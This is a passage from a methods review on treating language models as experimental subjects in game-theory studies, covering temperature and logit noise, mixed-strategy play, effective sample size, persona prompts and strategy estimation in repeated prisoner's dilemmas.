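Ranking models by these two scores would be a mistake because the same inconsistency in utility produces a lower score when κ/T is larger. Models with small score gaps therefore look more consistent. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest κ and the best score on both tests. In the fine-tuning trials, raising the target κ from 1 to 4 cut the score for irrelevant alternatives from 0.95 to 0.50.

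### Why reasoning breaks the identity

Everything so far assumes that the answer is the first token the model produces. If the model reasons first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the texts it might have written:

P(A) = Σ_z P(z) × P(A | z),

where z is a reasoning text. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the software samples a reasoning text token by token, like any other output.

An average of logit probabilities generally doesn't follow the logit formula. Suppose 80% of the texts a model writes before answering argue for A and leave a logit gap of 4 at the final token, while 20% argue for B and leave a gap of −4. The model then answers A 79% of the time. An analyst who treated this as a one-token choice would infer a gap of 1.3, which never occurs, and would predict that halving the temperature T raises the share of A answers to 93%. If T were halved only for the final token,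 the share would rise to just 80%, because the text already almost determines the answer. In practice T applies to every token, so halving it also changes how often each kind of text appears, and no simple formula gives the result.

Buchanan and Foster let four of the open-weight models reason before choosing. The estimated κ rose in all four, nearly fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B, so choices became more predictable. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in two. The estimated bias toward the option in one position also grew in all four, and for Qwen3 8B it switched from the first option to the second. An economist can still fit a logit model to answers given after reasoning, and the fitted λ will describe how closely those answers follow payoffs, but λ no longer has a known relation to T.

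Closed models don't always provide token probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's study, the Anthropic and OpenAI APIs returned none, while Google's returned them for the first token. Some APIs also accept no temperature setting. Others may drop unlikely tokens before sampling, using a setting called top-p that keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Sampling is identical to the logit model only if top-p is 1. With a logit gap of 1.5 and T = 0.5, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the second answer entirely and turn a 95% choice into a certainty.

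### Can a language model randomize?

If sampling supplies the right kind of noise, a model should do well in games that require unpredictable play. *Do Language Models Mix?* tests this with asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's payoff is listed first, the base prize u is $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
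|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

In equilibrium, each player randomizes to leave the other indifferent. Column's payoffs don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. Column should play Left with probability 1/k, because a smaller chance of winning must offset a larger prize for Top.

The experiment covered three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each game had 12 prompt variants, which used three pairs of letters in all four combinations of label and position. The open models gave 40 valid replies per variant and the closed ones gave 10.

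With reasoning on, every model responded to its own prize. When playing as Row at k = 8, the models chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time, where equilibrium requires 50%. People chose it 96% of the time in the original experiment. But similar rates don't show that people and models reach them in the same way, and the choices behind some of the other rates were very unlike mixing. The table below gives four cases with a $100 base prize.

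| Model and game | Listed first | Listed second | Pooled | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no reasoning, Top at k = 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning, Top at k = 2 | 98% | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning, Left at k = 4 | 92% | 3% | 48% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning, Left at k = 4 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 25% |

Gemma's pooled share equals the equilibrium exactly, but only because Gemma always took the first option and the order of the options was counterbalanced. Claude Haiku did much the same. Luna's answers did vary, although not in the equilibrium proportion. A logit model fitted to Gemma's pooled answers, with no term for position, would give a λ of zero, which implies pure noise, even though position perfectly predicted Gemma's choices.

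When the models answered without reasoning, 35 of 36 tests at k = 4 and k = 8 rejected the hypothesis that all 12 variants share one choice probability. With reasoning, order mattered mainly where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position bias is strongest near indifference.

Raising the temperature didn't fix the problem. The open models answered without reasoning at temperatures from 0.25 upwards, and a temperature was kept only if at least 95% of a first batch of replies were valid. Nemotron met this threshold up to T = 1, Qwen3.8 up to 1.25 and Gemma up to 1.5. At T = 2, 13% of Gemma's replies were unusable. Over the temperatures kept, the average share of a prompt's less common answer rose from 9% to 31% for Qwen3.8, but only from 1.5% to 7% for Gemma. The extra variation moved the share of each choice towards one half,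 whether or not that was the equilibrium mix. When Gemma played Column at k = 8, its share of Left rose from 28% to 32%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. This follows from the softmax formula, because dividing all the scores by a larger T makes the probabilities more equal.

#### Following a stated probability

A model could fail at this game because it picks the wrong mix or because it can't carry out the right one. In a second task, the model had no opponent and was told to choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1% to 99%.

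When reasoning was on and the two letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter. Luna chose the other letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840, whereas a player following the stated probabilities would have done so about 17% of the time. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. People tend to make a different error, matching their choice frequencies to the stated probabilities even when always picking the likelier option would pay more.

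Showing the models their previous choices brought their totals closer to the requested proportions, but did not make the choices random. When told to mix equally over ten decisions, five of the six models came within about 5 percentage points of an even split, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. At π = 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw similar alternation in ordinary matching pennies, where the larger models matched the equilibrium frequencies but remained easy to exploit.

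A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 did work. The models could request up to four numbers and use them in any way. In the stated-probability task, their average error fell from 15–19 points to 1–3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

In the game, Claude Haiku requested a number from the tool in nearly every decision and played close to equilibrium. Gemma requested one in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and kept playing Top. An opponent who had studied a model's earlier replies could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma, Qwen3.8, Gemini and Nemotron, while the estimated gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. So these models can carry out a mixed strategy with a suitable tool, but they don't reliably choose the right strategy.

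### What temperature can stand for

For one-token answers, T measures the decoding noise that the experimenter or API provider has set, and it is a poor stand-in for human error. In a logit model of people, larger stakes make mistakes rarer because they widen the utility gaps. If a model's raw scores were proportional to the prizes, multiplying every prize by ten would have the same effect as dividing T by ten. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose Top about 65% of the time as Row at k = 4, and a tenfold increase in prizes would then have pushed that share close to 100%. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a tenfold increase moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. The scores probably depend more on the prizes' relative sizes than on their dollar amounts, so a λ fitted at one payoff scale may not hold at another.

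T also does not represent differences between people. If 82% of a group choose the equal split, the group may consist of 82% who always choose it and 18% who never do. If a model chooses it 82% of the time at T = 1 in response to one prompt, every call had the same 82% chance. If asked again, the people in that group would all repeat their choices, while two calls to the model would agree only about 70% of the time. Raising T can therefore make a model's answers vary as much as a human sample's, but the variation comes from randomness in each call rather than differences between people. The repeated draws still come from one set of scores, which matters when counting subjects.

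Estimated noise reflects more than the sampling temperature T. The error rate ε in a strategy estimate includes sampling noise and any behavior that the listed strategies fail to explain. Richer statistical models can add separate terms for lapses of attention or limited planning. When an open-weight model gives one-token answers, the researcher can compute the sampling noise from the raw scores and see how much of the estimated noise is left over.

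At T = 0, the software doesn't sample, and the formula doesn't apply because it would divide by zero. A study should then report the share of prompts that produced each answer, with the number of different prompts as the sample size, however many calls the researcher makes. Choices at T = 0 show which option scores higher but not by how much, so they can't identify λ. A few repeated calls are still worth making because answers can vary even at this setting. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server processes requests in batches, and that the make-up of a batch can change the rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied options scores higher.

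In a repeated game, results at T = 0 may also be unrepresentative. In one of the random dilemmas that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated 98% of the time when the software always took the top token and 1% of the time at T = 0.7. This is probably because each move enters the record for the next round, so a slight preference for one move in the first round can determine how the rest of the game is played.

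At T = 1, the software samples from the network's unscaled scores, so this is the natural setting for estimating λ from choices. The report should give λ with T, top-p, the share of invalid replies and the results for each prompt variant. If the answers are single tokens, it can also give κ, which equals λ at T = 1.

A researcher who uses an API's default temperature may not know T. The accurate entry is then "provider default", with the date and the model's identifier, as for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Do Language Models Mix?*. Ratios of utility weights are still usable if the answers are single tokens and the logit model fits. The estimated λ applies to that service on that date, and a difference in λ between two models could be due to a difference between their default temperatures.

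## Deciding what counts as one subject

A thousand calls to one language model could count as one subject, a thousand subjects, or something in between. The number of subjects determines how wide the error bars should be and what a figure like "60% cooperation" describes.

### One chooser or many

Suppose 60% of the answers to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are cooperative. As with the equal splits in the previous section, the answers could come from a chooser who cooperates with probability 0.6 on every draw, or from a population in which 60% always cooperate and 40% always defect. It takes two choices per subject to tell these cases apart.

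| | Cooperates twice | Cooperates once | Never cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject cooperates with probability 0.6 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 60% always cooperate, 40% always defect | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between subjects. It is 0 in the first row, where all the variation is within subjects, and 1 in the second, where it is all between subjects. A real group of people would probably fall somewhere in between.

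Human experiments have the same problem if each person chooses only once. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses data from a money-request game in which almost every participant made a single request, and concludes that one choice is not enough to profile a person. An experimenter can ask the same person to choose again, but nothing links a language-model call made tomorrow to a particular call made today, because each starts from a fresh context. However the researcher pairs the calls, the result will be close to 36%, 48% and 16%.

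*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary, or a population, with each reply coming from a new individual. Some earlier studies had assumed the first and others the second. For repeated calls with one prompt, the two descriptions predict the same data. The first is more useful because, under the second, each individual would make only one choice, and we could not estimate anyone's preferences.

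Choices can be linked if some context carries over between them, such as a persona or a record of earlier moves. But when a model sees a record of its first choice, its second is partly a response to that text. Lin argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model can be consistent within a conversation simply because it is continuing its own text, without any underlying trait. A record doesn't always produce consistency, either. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* switched letters far more often than chance when they could see their previous choices.

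### Repeated draws and the effective sample size

Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. Similarly, forty replies to one prompt show a lot about how the model responds to that prompt but very little about how it would respond to a different wording.

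The design effect measures how much this matters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, take the formula from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of replies per prompt variant and ρ is now the share of the variance that lies between variants. Dividing the total number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a researcher uses 12 variants with 40 draws each, and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 39 = 36.1, so the 480 replies are worth about 13 independent ones. If half of them are cooperative, the 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points, whereas an analyst who treats all 480 as independent would report 4.5.

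Extra draws per variant barely increase the effective sample size. With 400 draws per variant, it rises only from 13.30 to 13.33, whereas spreading the original 480 calls over 24 variants nearly doubles it to 26.5. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from a reliability analysis, where going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a score's reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

This is the earlier random-effects calculation for wordings, expressed as a sample size, so it applies only if the variants are a sample from a larger set. If the question is how a model responds to one particular prompt, a thousand independent calls are a thousand observations. If the list of variants is complete, as with the four combinations of label and position, differences between them add no uncertainty.

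Claims about more than one game need larger clusters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every reply to them as one cluster. For one of its measurements, treating the rows of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. By the same standard, a study of social dilemmas in general would count 40 wordings of one prisoner's dilemma as one cluster.

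### Which unit suits which question

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalize about.

| Unit | A question it suits |
|---|---|
| Model | Do larger models cooperate more than smaller ones? |
| Snapshot (a dated, fixed version of a model) | Did an update change how the model plays? |
| Prompt variant | How does this snapshot play the game across reasonable wordings? |
| Persona | How much does play differ between the people the model is told to imitate? |
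| Conversation | Which strategy does this snapshot follow over many rounds, given this prompt? |

The most workable definition of a subject for estimating strategies and preferences is one combination of model version, prompt, persona and sampling setting. Replies under the same combination are repeated choices by one subject. The example above has 12 subjects, which is why its effective sample size is close to 12.

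In a repeated game, the rounds of a conversation depend on each other, so the conversation is the smallest independent unit. If two copies of a model play each other, their moves are also linked, so the pair is the unit. Likewise, a group of four in a public goods game gives one independent observation per game. Conversations with the same prompt can settle into different patterns of play, so a mix of strategies estimated for one model describes its conversations and needn't correspond to types of player.

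Questions about models in general are the hardest to answer because there are few models to compare. Clustered standard errors allow for correlation among replies from the same model, and multilevel models estimate a separate variance for each level of the data, but both still need enough models. In the workflow paper, Lin suggests at least about 20 models for a stable multilevel estimate, and advises treating results from fewer than about five as a description of the models tested. Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter threshold of about 50 clusters (here, models), and report that with 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Small-sample corrections help, but models that share training data and make the same mistakes probably provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would.

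Comparing two particular snapshots is easier. The researcher can give both the same 40 prompt variants, average the draws within each variant, and compute the standard error from the 40 differences between the snapshots. Lin recommends pairing because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. The result applies to those two snapshots and similar wordings. It can't show that one company's models are generally more cooperative than another's.

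### How much one model's answers vary

If repeated calls to a model behaved like a sample of people, their answers should vary about as much as people's. The best-known test uses the 11–20 money request game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. A request of 17 therefore suggests three steps of reasoning.

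Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran this game 1,000 times with each of eight models, using a separate session for each run. The advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20, while 108 people in the original experiment spread their requests more widely, with a median of 17. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.5, and a temperature of 1 gave roughly the same results. Adding the demographic details of real people to the prompts didn't make the answers more diverse.

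GPT-3.5 was the exception, with requests that varied more than people's. This doesn't show that it imitated a population better, because confusion about the rules can produce as much variation as a mix of cautious and strategic players. When Gao and colleagues asked it to explain its choices, its answers often gave 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, although 20 also guarantees one.

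These models are old, and later research isn't always comparable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a game called "11-20 Money Request", but in its version the lower request wins and the higher one earns nothing, so its results can't confirm or refute the earlier result.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran eight language models without personas 50 times in each of seven roles from five games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The answers still clustered around the most common human answer.

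One of their measures rewards typical answers and ignores missing variety, so a model that varies too little can look successful. It is the probability that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random person's answer. Suppose people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.50, while people compared with each other score 0.31. Several language models did score higher than people on this measure.

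Saxena and colleagues also tested ten "decision models", a new kind of model that gives a probability for every option on a list instead of writing text. The four leading ones came closer to the full human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons. But giving every option the same probability was also hard to beat, partly because people's answers were sometimes close to uniform. Decision models may solve the problem of too little spread in one-shot games, but we still can't tell from a predicted cooperation rate of 60% whether the same people would cooperate again.

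Their labor-market test shows more clearly that the models' choices lack the variation found among people. Real job applicants had chosen between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the share choosing each job changed gradually, as we would expect if people value flexibility differently. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other, much like a single applicant with a single cutoff.

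*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) also gives direct evidence that raising the temperature can't stand in for differences between people. It tested Qwen 2.5 models in a beauty contest, where players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3. More generally, higher temperatures widened a single peak, whereas human guesses form several clusters. Pooling models with different sizes and settings raised Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. But the researcher chose which settings to pool, so the similar spread isn't evidence of a similar mix of reasoning.

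Low variance seems to be common, though many studies don't check for it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human or other real-world data. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variance, and seven of those nine found less variance than in the comparison data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the uniformity to training models first to predict likely text and then to please users, and describes the problem as tractable.

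Comparisons of spread should also use the same kind of variation for people and models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people's cooperation rates varied more than any model's, and Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds. But the human figures combine differences between more than 90 participants with changes over time, while each model's figures come from blocks of ten rounds within one trial per condition. Some of the gap would appear even if every participant varied over time just as the model did. A fairer test would run many conversations per model and report the variation between conversations separately from the variation within them.

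### When the model itself is the object of study

Many researchers want to study a model's own behavior rather than simulate people. Lin's workflow distinguishes studies that treat a model as an "evaluation target" from those that use it as a human simulator. If a company uses one snapshot in a million negotiations, the people on the other side face that snapshot's distribution of choices, whether or not any human population shares it. Low variance is then a property of the product rather than a flaw in the sample. Even for simulations, Wu and colleagues accept that studying averages may require less diversity than studying how a whole population evolves.

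I find this reply convincing for studies of deployed models, but it only removes the need for a human-like population.

The prompts still matter, because deployments use many different ones. Suppose a snapshot cooperates 60% of the time on average, and a thousand deployments each make one choice. If every prompt gives a 60% chance of cooperation, the number of cooperative choices will almost always be between 550 and 650. But if 60% of prompts always produce cooperation, the rest always produce defection, and all thousand deployments share one prompt, then either all of them will cooperate or none will. A study of deployed models should therefore sample prompts from actual use, weight them by how often they occur, and report how much cooperation varies between them.

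## Using personas to create varied simulated subjects

Researchers who want a simulated population to vary as people do usually use persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a person with given traits or priorities. Persona prompts come in three main kinds, and the choices each kind produces are evidence of different things.

| Kind of persona | Example | What the choices can show |
|---|---|---|
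| Demographic | "You are a 47-year-old nurse with a college degree" | How the model expects such people to play |
| Instructed preference | "You only care about fairness between players" | Whether the model can act on a stated preference |
| Fitted to human data | A mix of types, in the proportions that best match people's choices | Whether the mix predicts what people do in other games |

None of them measures how the model plays by default, which takes a prompt without a persona.

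### Demographic personas

A demographic persona specifies traits such as age or occupation, and the model must infer how a person with those traits would play. Gao and colleagues found that such details didn't make requests in the 11–20 game more diverse. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested demographic personas in a setting that rewards variety. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a color, a letter and nine other things. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match another subject's answer or differ from it. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

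| | Any valid answer | Goal is to match | Goal is to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 14 of the models, using personas based on 50 randomly drawn human subjects from their study. Each persona prompt gave the subject's gender, age, occupation, race or ethnicity, and education. The personas moved the models' answers closer to people's, but the models were still significantly worse than people at differing. Between different models, the personas made matching harder and did not make differing easier.

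The models knew enough answers to vary more. When Ballestero and colleagues told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. The lack of variety is more likely to be because demographic details carry too little information. People of the same age, education and occupation name different cities and give different amounts in a dictator game. A model that always gave the average choice of a subject's demographic group would miss all the variation within groups, even if it knew every average.

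### How much variety the personas add

The variance of a simulated sample has two parts:

total variance = variance of the persona averages + average variance within a persona.

Suppose five personas, each used equally often, divide 100 points with another player, and their average offers are 48, 50, 50, 50 and 52. The variance of these averages is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/5, or 1.6. If each persona's repeated offers have a variance of 25, the total variance is 26.6 and the standard deviation is about 5. Differences between personas account for 1.6/26.6 of the total variance, or 6%, and the rest is variation between repeated offers from the same persona. If human offers have a standard deviation of 20, their variance is 400, about 15 times the total for the simulated subjects.

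The researcher could raise the standard deviation to 20 without making the sample much more like a human one. One way is to raise the sampling temperature until the variance within each persona reaches 398.4, but differences between personas would then account for only 0.4% of the total variance. Another is to write more extreme personas, with average offers of about 19, 50, 50, 50 and 81. The resulting sample would have the right mean and standard deviation, but its offers would form three narrow clusters, and almost no simulated subject would offer 35.

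It's therefore important to compare whole distributions. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the simulated choices would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. Each persona's average also needs to be based on enough replies. With ten replies per persona, chance alone would give the averages of five identical personas a variance of about 2, more than the real variance of 1.6 in this example.

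### Instructed preferences

In a well-known experiment, Horton and colleagues told language models what preferences to have. Their first draft, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3, and the 2026 version uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models. The games come from a 2002 study by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. In one of them, the chooser can take 400 for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. Someone who cares only about their own payoff or only about fairness takes the equal split, while someone who cares only about the total takes the other option.

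The researchers told each model to care about just one of these three things and had it play six such games 100 times each. The models followed their instructions almost perfectly. The main exceptions were DeepSeek and Llama, which didn't reliably choose equality when it left both players worse off.

This shows that the models can compare payoffs and connect a word like "fairness" to them, but not how much they care about fairness without the instruction. Fitting the weight w on the other player's payoff would give about 0 for the self-interested persona and about 0.5 for the one that cares about the total, because the instructions imply those values. The runs without a persona reveal more about the models themselves. In those runs, Llama played more selfishly, while the other three tended to favor the larger total.

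Instructed preferences are still useful for testing an estimator, because the researcher knows which preferences it should recover. For example, researchers have checked whether an estimator recovers 24 instructed preference profiles.

#### Selfish and unselfish personas

The vaguer a persona instruction is, the more the resulting play depends on the model. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) play trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona and no persona. They used the companies' chat websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Changing the persona had about 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as changing the model.

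That ratio depends on the personas. "Selfish" and "unselfish" are close to opposite extremes, and demographic descriptions would probably have changed play much less. Still, the ratio means that researchers comparing models have to hold the persona fixed. The sample is also smaller than it looks. Each model played 30 one-shot games per conversation, so the 600 to 700 games per condition come from only about 20 conversations.

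Ou and colleagues also used data from 82 women who had played both a similar trust game and a dictator game to check whether the personas were exaggerated. They classed women who gave less than 5 of 50 units in the dictator game as selfish and those who gave at least 15 as unselfish. Each group made up about 30% of the women. The table shows the approximate share of their points that receivers returned in the one-shot trust game.

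| | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | 18% | 20% |
| Bard | 17% | 37% |
| Claude | 0% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7% | 50% |

The two groups of women hardly differed as receivers, but the personas differed by 20 to 43 points. As senders, the unselfish women sent about 17 points more than the selfish ones. Bard reproduced that gap, but the gap was about 50 points for ChatGPT-4 and 67 for Claude. Part of the mismatch comes from the labels, because giving away 30% of the money in a dictator game isn't especially unselfish. Still, a simulated population of these personas would probably be far more polarized than the real one.

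The personas also did not reproduce how people respond to each other. In a six-round version of the game, both selfish and unselfish women sent about 13 to 14 percentage points more after their partner had returned 10 points more. ChatGPT-4 sent at most about 1 point more under either persona.

### Personas fitted to human data

Personas are more informative when human data determine the share of each. Horton and colleagues looked for the mix of their three personas that best reproduced people's choices in the six games. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total payoff and 10% concerned with fairness. They then used the mixes to predict play in more complicated two-stage games from the 2002 study. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 without personas.

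The researchers fitted these shares only to the percentage of people choosing each option, so the shares do not show how common each type is among humans. The shares also depend on the model. With the same human data, the best mixes for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek contained no fairness personas.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) developed this idea into a general procedure. The researcher writes candidate personas based on a theory, weights them to best fit human play in one game, and checks the weighted mix on related games before using it to predict play in new ones. Their main example is the 11–20 game, in which GPT-4o without a persona requested 19 in 87% of runs. Most of their ten candidates described how many steps ahead a person thinks. The best mix gave 47% of the weight to a persona that thinks one to three steps ahead and 34% to one that varies between zero and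 five.

The researchers measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the simulated distribution equals the human one and grows as the simulated distribution gives less probability to what people chose. The mix of personas cut the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3 in the original game. In two variants with different payoff rules, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

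The variants matter because personas can fit one game perfectly without predicting play in similar games. Manning and Horton also tried ten personas that each always pick one number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these reproduced human play in the original game exactly, but they did worse than using no persona in both variants. Splitting the original data into training and test halves wouldn't have exposed the problem, since both halves would come from the same game.

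The researchers then tested the theory-based mix on four new games with ranges of 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. They recorded its predictions before collecting choices from 955 people. The mix's error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without personas.

The gain was smaller for social preferences. The researchers used three personas, each with a score from 1 to 10 for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion, and tuned the scores on the six games from Charness and Rabin. In the two-stage games, the average error in predicting the share of people who chose an option fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second. But GPT-4o's training data probably included the published results of those games. In eight new three-player games with 494 participants, the error fell only from 0.26 to 0.21. People split fairly evenly in seven of the eight, so predicting 50%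 every time would probably have been about as accurate.

The tuned scores are also hard to interpret as preferences, because one of the three personas has the maximum score for both self-interest and inequity aversion.

### How demanding the control is

A no-persona control shows whether personas improve on the model's default play, but that default can be a weak baseline. Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the rules of the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 at random, and collected choices from about three people in each. The persona mix tuned on the original game, used without retuning, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability, on average, as GPT-4o without personas.

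The ratio was only 1.22 against a uniform guess, which treats every allowed number as equally likely. The uniform guess therefore beat GPT-4o without personas by a factor of about 1.26, which is slightly more than half of the mix's gain on a log scale. Much of the gain came from spreading the predictions out. The rest is still a real improvement, and the result applies to the whole family of games because the tested games are a random sample from it.

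### One type for each person

A simulated population can match people's choices in each game separately and still get wrong how a subject's choices in one game relate to their choices in another. For example, simulated subjects who are generous as dictators might be the least trusting as investors, when the opposite is true of people. Testing for this requires each simulated subject to play several games, and it requires data from people who each played the same games.

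*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) fits personas to individual people. Each persona is a type vector, a list of traits with levels, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, which goes into the prompt. The researchers used five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) and had GPT-4.1 play ten roles from well-known games. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five of the roles, they looked for the single vector that best reproduced all of that person's choices.

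Without a persona, the model's choices typically differed from a person's by 29% of the range of options. A vector with one trait reduced this gap to 13%, and the improvement leveled off after three traits. But for 448 of the 1,734 people, no vector reduced the gap to 10% or less.

The researchers also fitted each person's vector to all but one of the games and used it to predict their play in the remaining one. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game. The same ratio was 1.43 for a randomly drawn human choice and 1.73 for a random guess. The 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the number of traits that worked best in each game. It's still good evidence that personas can capture some stable differences between people as well as add spread.

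As a further control, Jackson and colleagues tried placebo traits, such as fondness for the smell of old books. A single placebo trait substantially improved the fit to individuals, because any variation in play gives the fitting procedure more choices to match. Adding more placebo traits soon stopped improving the fit, and with two or more traits the economic ones fitted best. If a study compares its personas only with a no-persona prompt, meaningless traits could also produce some of the improvement attributed to the theory.

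Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit doesn't establish what the traits mean. When they fitted the distribution of play in each role, the best set of three traits was risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. It left out altruism and fairness, although the roles include the dictator and both sides of the ultimatum game. Setting altruism to 4 makes GPT-4.1 play in a certain way, but that level has no fixed relation to the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff. To estimate that weight, a researcher still has to fit a utility function to the choices.

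## Estimating the mix of strategies in repeated games

The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) is the standard way to infer strategies from play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It estimates what share of subjects follow each strategy on a fixed list, allowing for errors. Economists have used it widely since Dal Bó and Fréchette applied it to students' play in 2011, and Dvorak (2023) presents *stratEst*, a free software package that does the calculations. The same package can analyze a language model's moves. What the results mean depends mostly on the list of strategies and the opponents the researcher chooses beforehand.

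### The likelihood, step by step

1. Choose a list of candidate strategies.
2. For each strategy and each round, work out which action the strategy prescribes, given what both players actually did in earlier rounds.
3. Give the observed action a probability of 1 − ε if it matches the prescription and ε if it doesn't, where ε is the error rate.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all of a subject's rounds. If strategy k matches m of T rounds, the product is (1 − ε)^m × ε^(T − m).
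5. Average the products over the strategies, weighting each by its share π_k. Take the logarithm, add up over subjects, and find the shares and the ε that make the total as large as possible.

In symbols, the estimates maximize

Σ_i ln[ Σ_k π_k (1 − ε)^(m_ik) ε^(T_i − m_ik) ],

where i stands for the subject and the shares sum to one.

Suppose a language model plays ten rounds in which the opponent defects only in round 5 and the model defects only in round 6.

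| | Rounds 1–5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Rounds 8–10 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's actual play | C | D | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | 10 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | 9 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C | 9 |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | 6 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | 1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift wrongly predicts defection in round 7, because the model had just defected against a cooperator and the rule repeats a move that earned the top payoff. Both players cooperate in round 7, so the rule prescribes cooperation again from round 8. Grim trigger never returns to cooperation once it starts defecting, so it mispredicts all of the last four rounds.

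With ε = 0.05, the likelihood is 0.95^10, or 0.599, for tit-for-tat and 0.95^9 × 0.05, or 0.032, for each of the two rules with nine matches. It is about 0.000005 for grim trigger and practically zero for always defect. If all five rules start with equal weights, the posterior probability of tit-for-tat is about 0.90.

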